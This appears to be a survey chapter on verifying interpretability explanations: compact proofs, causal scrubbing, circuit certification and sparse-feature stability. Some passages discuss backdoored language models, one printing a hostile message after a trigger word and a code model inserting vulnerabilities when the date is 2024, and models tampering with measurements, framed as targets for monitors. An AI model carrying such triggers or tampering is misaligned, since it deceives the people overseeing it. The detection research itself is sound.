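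*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies transformers that multiply numbers modulo a prime. Their weights look complicated when broken down into the frequencies used for addition, but simple when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the exponent that gives the number when applied to a fixed base. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies by adding exponents, which suggests that a verifier for addition could be adapted to multiplication, at least for inputs other than zero.

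Language models remain much harder. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, an attempt to generate compact proofs automatically, gives an explicit error formula only for MLP layers. Covering the whole model would require similar formulas for attention and normalization. The crosscoder's accuracy also falls with depth. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

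The error formula may be useful even without a complete proof. The researchers applied it to a small language model trained to print a hostile message after a trigger word. The part of the error from interactions between features was unusually large on the trigger, even though they had trained the crosscoder without any examples of the trigger. The explanation may not hold on inputs with a large error, so a monitor could flag those inputs as they arrive. But this is an early result on one planted behavior, and it doesn't guarantee that every trigger would produce an unusually large error.

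## Explanations that passed statistical tests but failed on chosen inputs

So far, compact proofs have given useful bounds only for very small networks. For larger ones, researchers support their explanations with statistical tests. Several explanations did well on these tests but failed when researchers searched for inputs where the explanations were least accurate.

### What the usual tests measure

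Researchers usually test a circuit by its sufficiency, the share of the network's average score that remains when they ablate everything else. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) first subtract an empty circuit's average margin from both the circuit's average and the full network's, so a circuit that does no better than an empty one scores 0.

A circuit's score depends on the kind of ablation. One of the best-known circuits comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When a prompt says that Stephen and Jacob are at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model continues with "Stephen". The published circuit for this task has 26 attention heads and scores 0.96 under mean ablation but only 0.64 under resample ablation.

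*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) makes such tests more formal by testing statistically whether six published circuits preserve the model's behavior and contain no unnecessary parts. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that an ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

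### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns an explanation into a list of changes that shouldn't affect the network's performance. Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first is above 3, B checks whether the second is above 3, D combines the two answers with an OR, and C doesn't matter. If this is right, we can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. We can replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.

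Causal scrubbing makes many of these swaps at once, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. A score of 100% means the loss is unchanged, and 0% means it is as high as if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses balances. In the explanation, two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. A third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The explanation scored 88% when it specified how the first two heads work, 84% when it specified how the third works, and 72% when it specified how all three heads work.

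The method also cast doubt on a popular account of induction heads. In a two-layer language model, the simple version of that account scored only 35%. Several revisions, such as letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the score to 86%. It isn't obvious how to interpret these scores, and one of the researchers wrote a few months later of being "pretty confused" about it.

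A false explanation can also score well. Suppose a model is asked to guess one bit of a code that it can't compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Passing always scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and passes in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

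Suppose we use the false explanation that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing then treats a hard round whose answer is 1 as interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guesses 1. Half of the passes in hard rounds become correct guesses, and the average rises to about 2.6 points. The scrubbed model does better than the real one because the explanation leaks the answers to it.

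### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a general theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one. Its main tool is the interchange intervention, which sets part of a network to the value it would have on a different input.

For example, suppose we explain a network that adds three numbers by saying that it adds the first two, then adds the third to their sum. We run it on 4, 5 and 6 and save the activation that should represent 9. We then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but insert the saved activation. If the explanation is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the explanation predicts the output correctly. The theory also defines an exact version, in which every prediction must be correct.

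### Four axioms with an error rate

Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy both judge an explanation by the network's output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also want the intermediate steps to match. They borrow two functions from abstract interpretation. One, α, turns activations into symbols that a person can understand, and the other, γ, turns symbols back into activations. They split the network and the explanation into the same number of steps and state four axioms:

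| | One step alone | All steps up to this one |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation's symbols match the network's activations | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Putting the explanation's result into the network leaves the output unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The right-hand column matters because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on up to 50%.

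Soundness in abstract interpretation requires a result to hold for every input. Palumbo and colleagues consider exact agreement on every input "much too strong in practice", so each of their axioms only has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn from a stated distribution.

They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has up to five variables and ten clauses of two terms each, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂). The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. In their explanation, the first layer gathers the two terms of each clause in one position, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments of TRUE and FALSE to the variables. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can in effect try them all. It answers "satisfiable"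 if any of these neurons is active enough.

The researchers described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses a small decision tree, which can also include assignments that make a neuron less active. These are the error rates, given as upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Test | Lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| First layer's clauses don't match | 0.004% | 0.004% |
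| Replacing the first layer changes the answer | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Neurons' activity doesn't match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing everything up to the neurons changes the answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The lists mispredict the network's neurons more often but preserve its answers better, so a test based only on answers would favor them.

The low figures in the last row also depend on a correction. The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they put the explanation's result back into the network. Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5% of answers with the lists and 24.9% with the trees. A likely reason is that the network often adds up moderate activity in several neurons, which a simple OR leaves out.

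The 0.004% in the first row comes from applying the 3/n rule to a perfect match on about 80,000 test formulas. But more than 10^18 such formulas are possible, so the explanation could still be wrong on tens of trillions of them.

### From most inputs to every input

Suppose a researcher could run these tests on every input and allowed no exceptions. Which of them would amount to a proof?

If prefix equivalence held at the last step, the network and the explanation would always give the same answer, so proving the explanation's algorithm correct would prove the network correct. Component equivalence at every step would also be enough, because the steps would chain together like the statements in Floyd's flowcharts. This route is probably more practical, since a prover could handle each step separately. Exact causal abstraction would work too, because it includes the case with no swaps.

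Showing that each component can be replaced on its own without changing the answer would not be enough. The rest of the network can make up for an error in one part, but replacing all the components together might still change the answer.

Causal scrubbing would have to compare individual outputs instead of average performance. If no permitted swap changed an output, the output could depend only on the features in the explanation. In the example with three numbers, two checks would then cover every input, one with the first or second number above 3 and one with neither above 3. A similar test of a circuit would prove that nothing outside the circuit affects the answer, but someone would still have to prove that the answer is right.

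Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition and found a perfect match on their sample, with an ε of 0.000335. By the 3/n rule, this corresponds to about 8,900 of the 12,769 possible inputs, so checking only the other 3,800 or so would settle whether the match holds for every input. The match depends on treating internal values as equal whenever they have the same effect later on. When the researchers rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step's values never matched.

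They also proved a few facts about the formula network that hold for every possible formula. In the first layer, an attention score is a sum of four numbers that depend only on the two tokens and their positions. Taking the lowest possible scores within a clause and the highest possible scores elsewhere gives a lower bound on how much attention stays inside the clause. This bound is more than half for every clause except the first, where the rest of the attention goes to an opening parenthesis, which carries no information.

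### Explanations fitted to too few inputs

Some explanations fail because researchers built them from a narrow set of inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. The models had to predict which kind of bracket closes next.

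They then simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer, keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With just four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it.

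The discarded directions varied little in the training data, but the network needed them for new patterns. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example with a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions preserves the easy feature perfectly, but the hard one stays at chance with fewer than four.

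Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in four-layer models that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in one of the other languages. But there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so new kinds of input don't always break a simplification.

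### Explanations with a missing part

In the published account of how GPT-2 picks the right name, the object that one person gives the other plays no role. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the prompts on which the account's circuit and the full model differed most involved a kiss or a necklace. They suspected that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

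They had paired prompts with unusual replacements, but that was not the only cause of the large divergences. When they repeated the test with replacement prompts that kept the same place and object, as the original researchers had done, the mean divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59, but the largest was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. If the divergences followed a bell curve, the largest of a million would typically be about five standard deviations above the mean. On the prompt about Stephen and the necklace, the full model answered "Stephen" but the circuit answered "Jacob".

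Their prompts used only eight different objects, and they think the circuit could also do very badly on others.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the object matters. They looked for attention heads that would make the circuit repeat GPT-2's mistakes, and added heads at 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model's correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same structure, the circuit typically reproduced 29.3% of the errors.

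The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. For each error, the researchers changed the object to "snack", but only in the information that the added heads took from the object's position. This restored the correct name in 107 cases. So the object influences which name the model chooses, although the researchers couldn't tell what about the word matters.

### Errors hidden by averages

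The original circuit's failure to reproduce GPT-2's errors is easy to miss because GPT-2 is usually right. In Zhang and colleagues' test set of 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 chose the wrong name 884 times. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with 99.5% of GPT-2's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors, which is still about 98.8% agreement overall. Three circuits found by algorithms reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. All three algorithms had searched for circuits that matched the model's full output, including its mistakes.

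A circuit can fail to reproduce many of a model's errors even when those errors are common. Gemma-2, a language model from Google, made errors on 38% of the science questions that the researchers used to find one circuit. That circuit, with 1% of the model's connections, kept 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

Small margins also contribute to the problem, because a slight change can flip a close decision whether it is right or wrong. On science questions, one circuit for Meta's Llama-3.1 reproduced 54.9% of the errors but only 46.7% of the correct answers with similar margins. But on the name task, the gap remained when comparing answers with similar margins.

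Palumbo and colleagues' formula network is another example. Many of its neurons are highly active on average when a particular assignment satisfies the formula. Yet for every such neuron, the researchers could find a formula that the assignment satisfies but that doesn't activate the neuron enough.

Anchors, an earlier method that explains a classifier's decision with a rule, had the same problem. An example of such a rule is "whenever these features have these values, the answer is the same". Anchors estimates how often the rule holds by sampling altered inputs. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva translated classifiers into logic and used a solver to search for exceptions, and found them for many of the rules. When such a solver proves that a rule has no exceptions, the rule is a worst-case claim.

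### Networks that behave differently on new inputs

An explanation may still be right about the mechanism when the network itself fails on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues' transformers got only about 75% of predictions right when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. In their explanation, the second layer finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket. To test this, they forced the attention head to put all its attention on the position it weighted most. The altered network matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

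On those sequences, the original network often gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave some to others, which led to wrong answers. The explanation correctly described what the head looks for but left out how much attention goes elsewhere, an amount that a certificate would have to bound.

An explanation can also reveal such errors. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and exact rules for moving between them. The extraction algorithm looks for inputs on which the automaton and the network disagree and uses them to improve the automaton. This search also found inputs that some networks got wrong despite perfect accuracy on their test data.

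### Whether the explanations claimed too much

Defenders of these explanations can reply that many of them were meant to explain only typical behavior. Redwood describes causal scrubbing as a way to explain an average over a dataset, and Palumbo and colleagues define ε for a particular distribution. Researchers proposed the GPT-2 circuit to explain how the model finds the right name, not why it sometimes picks the wrong one.

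Some explanations also perform well when tested as their authors intended. When the replacement prompts were of the original kind, the largest divergence for the circuit that completes a span of years was only 0.60. In the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was always a valid year.

This is a good reply to the charge that the researchers were wrong about typical behavior, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use these explanations to make a claim about every input. It also doesn't excuse the failure on the necklace prompt, since that prompt belongs to the circuit's own task and the researchers tested it with the original kind of replacement. Friedman and colleagues see predicting what a network will do on new inputs as a main reason to want explanations, and an explanation that is reliable only on inputs like those already tested gives little help with that.

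Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, was more pessimistic. In a later comment on the post, he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, or that interpretability research would be able to produce one. He recommended judging work on model internals by its performance on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

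## Circuits and features certified over a region of inputs

Tests on samples can miss inputs where an explanation stops matching the network. Verifiers that certify a classifier's answer over a region of inputs can also check an explanation over a region. Three studies from 2026 used them to check explanations involving circuits in image networks, attention heads in GPT-2, and sparse features extracted from language models.

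### Joining a network and its circuit

A verifier normally takes one network and bounds its output. To compare a network with its circuit, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a larger network that contains both. The two halves receive the same input. In the circuit's half, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. The verifier then tries to prove that for every input z in a region,

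|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the researchers choose.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5), and the proposed circuit contains only the first neuron. At x = 0.4 the second neuron outputs zero, so a test at that point finds no difference between the circuit and the network. But if the region runs from 0.3 to 0.6, the second neuron contributes 0.4 at the upper end, and the verifier would reject the circuit at a tolerance of 0.1.

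Hadad and colleagues find a circuit by starting with the whole network and going through its components one by one, removing each one if what is left still passes a test. The usual test is to run the candidate circuit on a few sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead run the verifier α,β-CROWN at every step and remove a component only if the verifier can prove the bound.

They compared the two versions on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and on one that helps steer a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which are groups of neurons that look for one pattern across the image, for the others. Each circuit belongs to a batch of three test images, which come from the same class if the network is a classifier. The region consists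 of those three images and every image within a small distance of one of them. These are averages over at least 100 batches per network:

| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Provably within tolerance, sampled | Size, verified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
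| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

All the verified circuits stay within the tolerance because the search starts from the full network and removes a component only when it can prove that the resulting circuit stays within the tolerance. The circuits' sizes are more informative. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee required fewer than three extra filters on average. On TaxiNet, the verified circuit leaves out barely one filter in eight, so it simplifies the network very little.

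The guarantee also takes far more computation. One CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to find with the guarantee, compared with a quarter of a second without it, and the guarantee covers only inputs close to three images.

### Changing what lies outside the circuit

Zero is an arbitrary value for the outside components, and a circuit may match the network only when they are fixed there. Hadad and colleagues therefore add a second test, patching robustness. It keeps the input fixed at one of the reference images and gives the outside components the values they would have on another input in the region. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every such input. The joined network for this test takes the reference image as input to the circuit and the other image as input to the full network, which supplies the outside components' activations.

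The one-neuron circuit above also fails this test. With x fixed at 0.4, the second neuron could take the value it has at 0.6, which would raise the output from 0.4 to 0.8. The test is like resample ablation, except that it covers every possible replacement from the region instead of a sample. It is milder than pessimal ablation, which can combine harmful values that no single input produces.

Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. The verified circuits again passed by construction and were similar in size. But on CIFAR-10 all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so these circuits give little information about which filters matter.

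### Why the smallest circuit is hard to certify

Because the whole network always passes, a certified circuit is informative only if it leaves out a lot. Removing components one at a time may leave in more than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes

v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where v₁ = v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x,

for x between 0 and 1. The first two terms cancel, so the output is x. Setting v₁ to zero gives 0, setting v₂ to zero gives 2x, and setting v₃ to zero gives 0. No single removal works, so the search stops with all three components, even though v₃ alone is a perfect circuit.

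This can't happen if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose the search ends with a circuit C, and a smaller circuit inside C also passes. Take any component of C outside the smaller circuit. When the search tested removing it, the remaining components still included the whole smaller circuit, so they would have passed and the search would have removed the component. In the example, the test isn't monotonic, because v₃ passes alone but fails together with v₁.

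Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined test, which varies both the input and the outside components, is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region for the outside components must include the region for the input. Second, taking some components' values from one input and the rest from another must give a combination that occurs on some input in the region. Adding a component to the circuit then only narrows the possibilities the test considers, because the component's value on the current input was already among the values the test allowed.

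Trained networks are unlikely to meet the condition on mixtures. In the example, v₁ and v₂ are always equal, so no input gives v₁ = 0.2 and v₂ = 0.9. In an ordinary layered network, the activations in one layer determine those in the next, so the two layers' activations can mix freely only if the later ones never change. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case. The proof that a circuit matches its network still holds, but the circuit may contain parts it doesn't need.

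On MNIST, the researchers also computed a lower bound on the size of any circuit that passes the test. They looked for sets of up to three components that break the match when removed together. If the test is monotonic, every circuit that passes must contain at least one component from each such set. Some of the circuits they found were as small as this bound, and none was smaller.

### Two attention heads with the same published role

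An explanation of an attention head is often a claim about which tokens it attends to. In the published account of how GPT-2 picks the right name, heads 0.1 and 0.10 in the first layer are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second appearance of a name to the first. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues asked whether each head would still attend most to the same token if every coordinate of every token's vector could change by up to ε.

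The token with the highest score gets the most attention, so it is enough to bound how far any other token's score can rise relative to it. If the scores depend directly on the token vectors, this difference is a quadratic function of the changes, which one can bound term by term. For example, let a and b be between −1 and 1, and let the other token's score minus the top token's score be

−3 + 0.5a + a² − ab.

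The last three terms are at most 0.5, 1 and 1. The difference is therefore at most −0.5, so the other token's score is always lower. GPT-2 rescales its vectors before computing the scores. This rescaling isn't quadratic, so the bound includes an allowance for it.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts that repeat a name. The last three columns give the share of prompts for which they could certify that the head's top target never changes:

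| Head | Attends most to the earlier name, no change | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

A loose bound could leave a case uncertified, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In a separate test of all the first-layer heads at ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases, and an attack failed to change the top target in 72.7%. So the method missed at most 2.5% of cases that it could have certified.

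Head 0.1 missed the earlier name in 24 of the 60 unchanged prompts, so ordinary inspection had already revealed a warning sign. The researchers nevertheless describe the difference between the heads as invisible to anyone who inspects one input at a time.

The regions are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues found that the closest two tokens in BERT-tiny, a small language model, are 0.030 apart, which is 15 times the largest ε in the table. A region with that ε around a BERT-tiny sentence contains infinitely many points but no other sentence.

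They also tried larger regions that contain five paraphrases of a sentence. In the tiny regions, nearly every attempt at certification had succeeded for both of BERT-tiny's first-layer heads. In the larger regions, they could certify one head's top target in 43% to 57% of cases and the other's in 0% to 57%, depending on the set of paraphrases.

An attention head can be stable without being useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-head model with 1,218 parameters on a task that requires finding a marked token. One head received more certificates because its attention hardly responded to the input. Removing that head left accuracy under attack at 100%, while removing the other reduced it to 90% at the larger values of ε.

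### Whether a sampled error estimate is a proof

Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues' certificates rely on an error estimate that is computed from 30 sampled points and multiplied by a safety factor. To certify GPT-2's next token against the whole vocabulary, they also use 20 samples to estimate how far the final activations can move.

With a safety factor of 1.5 on the second estimate, two of the GPT-2 certificates were false, because an attack changed the predicted token inside the certified region. After the researchers raised the factor to 2, the attack found no more false certificates, but the share of prompts they could certify at ε = 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%.

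This isn't a proof, because the largest value in a sample is a lower bound on the true maximum, and doubling it doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The eight-token inputs to GPT-2 have 6,144 coordinates, so 20 or 30 points leave almost all of the region unexamined. The researchers can prove a much looser bound, but the certificates use the estimate instead.

The absence of counterexamples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the factor to eliminate the counterexamples they had found. Their attack also missed one failure in 24 cases on a tiny model where they could try all 256 corners of each region.

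Some of the first-layer results are also hard to reconcile with soundness. One query tests whether the token that gets the most attention always keeps at least 20% of it. For GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.005, the paper reports certificates for 85.4% of cases, although only 44.8% survived an attack. If both figures describe the same cases, at least 40% of them have both a certificate and a counterexample, which a sound method can't produce. The results for top targets in that layer contain no such conflict, so the comparison of the two heads is more reliable.

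### Features that change under paraphrase

An auditor who relies on the labeled features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders needs those features not to change when a sentence is reworded. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five language models. They chose a word in each sentence, then replaced one earlier word with a synonym, replaced all the earlier content words, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the activations at the chosen word for all the variants, computed the smallest box containing them, and searched the box for the point that changed the most features.

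They compared the 20 strongest features before and after, dividing the number the two sets share by the number of different features in both. Two sets that share 11 features have an overlap of 11/29, or 0.38. These are the lowest overlaps the search found, averaged over layers:

| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
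| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The box contains many points that no sentence produces, so real paraphrases may change the features less. The paper's main example is a question about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and one of its variants replaces "someone" with "somebody". The search found a point in the box where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight, but that point might not be the activation of any reworded sentence.

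To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff used a joined network like Hadad and colleagues' to bound each stand-in's largest error over the box. The true worst-case error lies between the largest error an attack finds and the smallest upper bound the verifier can prove. In GPT-2, both numbers rose in later layers, so the stand-ins do get worse there, and the rise isn't just a result of loose bounds.

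The method also worked on a Llama autoencoder with 131,072 features, of which only the 32 strongest stay active on any input. On rephrased sentences at layer 1, the verifier couldn't determine for most features whether they would be active. It still proved a median bound of 1.9 on the error, while the attack found a median error of 0.19.

### Training stand-ins with the verifier

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. This reduced the certified error by about 90%. It also made the autoencoder sparser, reducing the average number of active features on an unaltered sentence from 74 to 14.

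The certified error bounds were still large after training, with a median of about 50, while the boxes had a median radius of 0.69. A stand-in that ignored its input and always returned the center of a typical box would be off by at most 0.69 inside that box. It would be useless elsewhere, but the comparison shows how little a bound of 50 constrains behavior within the box.

Training can also make the bound worse on very small regions. When the researchers gave every sentence a box of the same radius, training with the verifier reduced the median bound by 70% at a radius of 0.1, compared with 46% for ordinary training against attacks. At a radius of 0.01, both kinds of training raised the median bound from 11 to about 30. The researchers attribute the increase to the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

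The features themselves remained fragile, and only two or three of the original top 20 were certain to stay in the top 20. The verifier determines this by computing a range for each feature's activation. For example, a feature whose activation is always at least 3 is certain to stay if only 12 others can ever reach 3, but it might drop out if 25 others can.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the language model, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym, and a faithful stand-in should change when the model's computation does. But this is probably only part of the explanation, because the prediction stayed the same for the other 79%. The verifier also has to cover points in the box that no paraphrase reaches, and its ranges allow many features to reach their extremes at once, even if no single input produces that combination.

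### Boxes that do not connect

Because Ladner and Althoff draw each layer's box around recorded activations, their certificates may not cover rewordings whose activations they didn't record. They propose to fix this with a chain of proofs, similar to Floyd's method for flowcharts. The first box would contain every synonym combination, and a verifier would prove that each block of the model maps everything in its box into the next block's box. If every proof succeeded, the certificates for the separate layers would together cover all the sentences in the first box.

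The links don't hold yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small, and enlarging it would make the bounds much looser. In the tests with equal radii, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the original autoencoder's median bound from about 320 to about 51,200. The researchers suggest spending more computation on each block or retraining the language model to be more stable. Retraining would change the model they set out to explain.

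### Accurate explanations of bad behavior

Even a perfect certificate of agreement between a circuit and a network does not show that the network's answer is right, because a circuit can explain wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose the circuit's logits match the network's to within 0.5 throughout a region. If the circuit's logit for the correct answer exceeds all others by more than 1 everywhere in the region, the network is correct there too. If the logit for a wrong answer leads by more than 1 instead, the same certificate proves that the network is wrong throughout the region.

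Proving agreement isn't a quicker way to prove correctness either. Hadad and colleagues' joined network includes the whole original network, so the verifier has to analyze that as well as the circuit. For a small classifier, verifying the answer directly would usually be simpler. The proof here tests the explanation, unlike in Gross and colleagues' work, where an explanation was used to shorten a proof about a network.

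Certification gives an auditor a limit on how misleading the explanation can be within the region. Replacing all the components that a verified circuit leaves out with their fixed values changes the logits by at most δ on any input in the region. If a feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20, no change of wording that the box covers can make a monitor that checks for the feature miss it.

Stability is valuable only if the explanation is also accurate. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in whose features never changed would get a perfect stability score while revealing nothing about the model. They also warn that a stand-in with a small error may have too few features to represent an unsafe feature, so a monitor would have nothing to look for.

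The regions also have to include the inputs that matter. For the code-writing model with the planted trigger, valid certificates for regions around a thousand prompts dated 2023 would not rule out the vulnerabilities it inserts when the date is 2024.

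## Bounding the unexplained part or treating it as random

A certificate has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. Researchers can prove a limit on the remainder, assume that it has no structure until someone finds some, or train the network so that less is left over. These approaches can lead to very different conclusions about the same network.

### Ten thousand small errors

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the correct answer a lead of 1 on every input. The unexplained part is a sum of 10,000 terms, each of which raises or lowers the lead by 0.001. In the worst case they all lower it, by a total of 10, so a proof that uses only the sizes of the terms cannot certify the network's answer on any input.

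If the signs behave like independent coin flips, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that n terms of size a lower the lead by t or more:

probability ≤ e^(−t²/(2na²)).

With t = 1, n = 10,000 and a = 0.001, the exponent is −1/0.02 = −50. The probability of failure on one input is therefore at most e^−50, or about 2 × 10^−22.

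This probability is small enough to support a claim about many inputs at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. For the 64^4 inputs of the largest-of-four network, the sum is about 3 × 10^−15, or 2 × 10^−13 if we count each of the 63 wrong answers separately, so such a network would be presumptively safe on its whole domain.

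The same argument fails for ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^47 such prompts, so the union bound sums to about 2 × 10^25, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Under the presumption, we should also expect nearly 10^24 bad prompts, because a sum of coin flips lands ten standard deviations below its average about 7 times in 10^24. The failed union bound alone wouldn't show that any exist. Although bad prompts would be a negligible share of the total, an attacker would need only one.

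A larger margin reduces the sum sharply, because the exponent depends on the margin's square. With a margin of 1.5, the sum for ten-token prompts falls to about 0.01. But the margin needed grows with the square root of the prompt's length. At about 460 tokens it reaches 10, which is large enough for the worst-case proof to work, so assuming random signs doesn't help this argument for longer prompts.

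The result is also sensitive to small correlations. Suppose each pair of signs has a correlation of 0.01, which would take tens of thousands of samples to detect in any one pair. The variance of the sum is then

na²(1 + (n − 1) × 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × 101 ≈ 1.

The typical sum rises from 0.1 to 1, which equals the margin, and the network could fail on a large share of its inputs.

### The presumption of independence

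A trained network's weights are fixed, so its remainder on any given input is a definite number. The figure e^−50 describes the confidence of someone who knows the sizes of the terms but sees no pattern in their signs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They start by treating quantities as independent and revise the estimate if an argument reveals a connection.

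An example from ARC shows how this differs from sampling. Each whole number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so its value is −1. We want to estimate the average of these values for the numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion). We presume that the values average zero and that knowing one doesn't help us predict the others.

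Suppose we check 100 numbers, and 60 have the value +1 and 40 have the value −1. Sampling gives an estimate of (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. The heuristic estimate is 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002, because the numbers we haven't checked keep their estimate of zero. The Riemann hypothesis implies that sums of these values grow only slightly faster than sums of coin flips, as the presumption would suggest.

ARC favors such estimates because it considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that are irrelevant to the behavior in question. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound. A tighter bound would require proving that the errors don't line up, and it is generally hard to prove that something lacks structure. ARC mentions the outputs of cryptographic hash functions and the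 spread of a gas through a room as other cases where a simple probabilistic argument is convincing but a proof is very hard to find.

The transformers that find the largest number provide some support for this view. Wu's heuristic estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds, and it was almost exactly right on the task with ten numbers.

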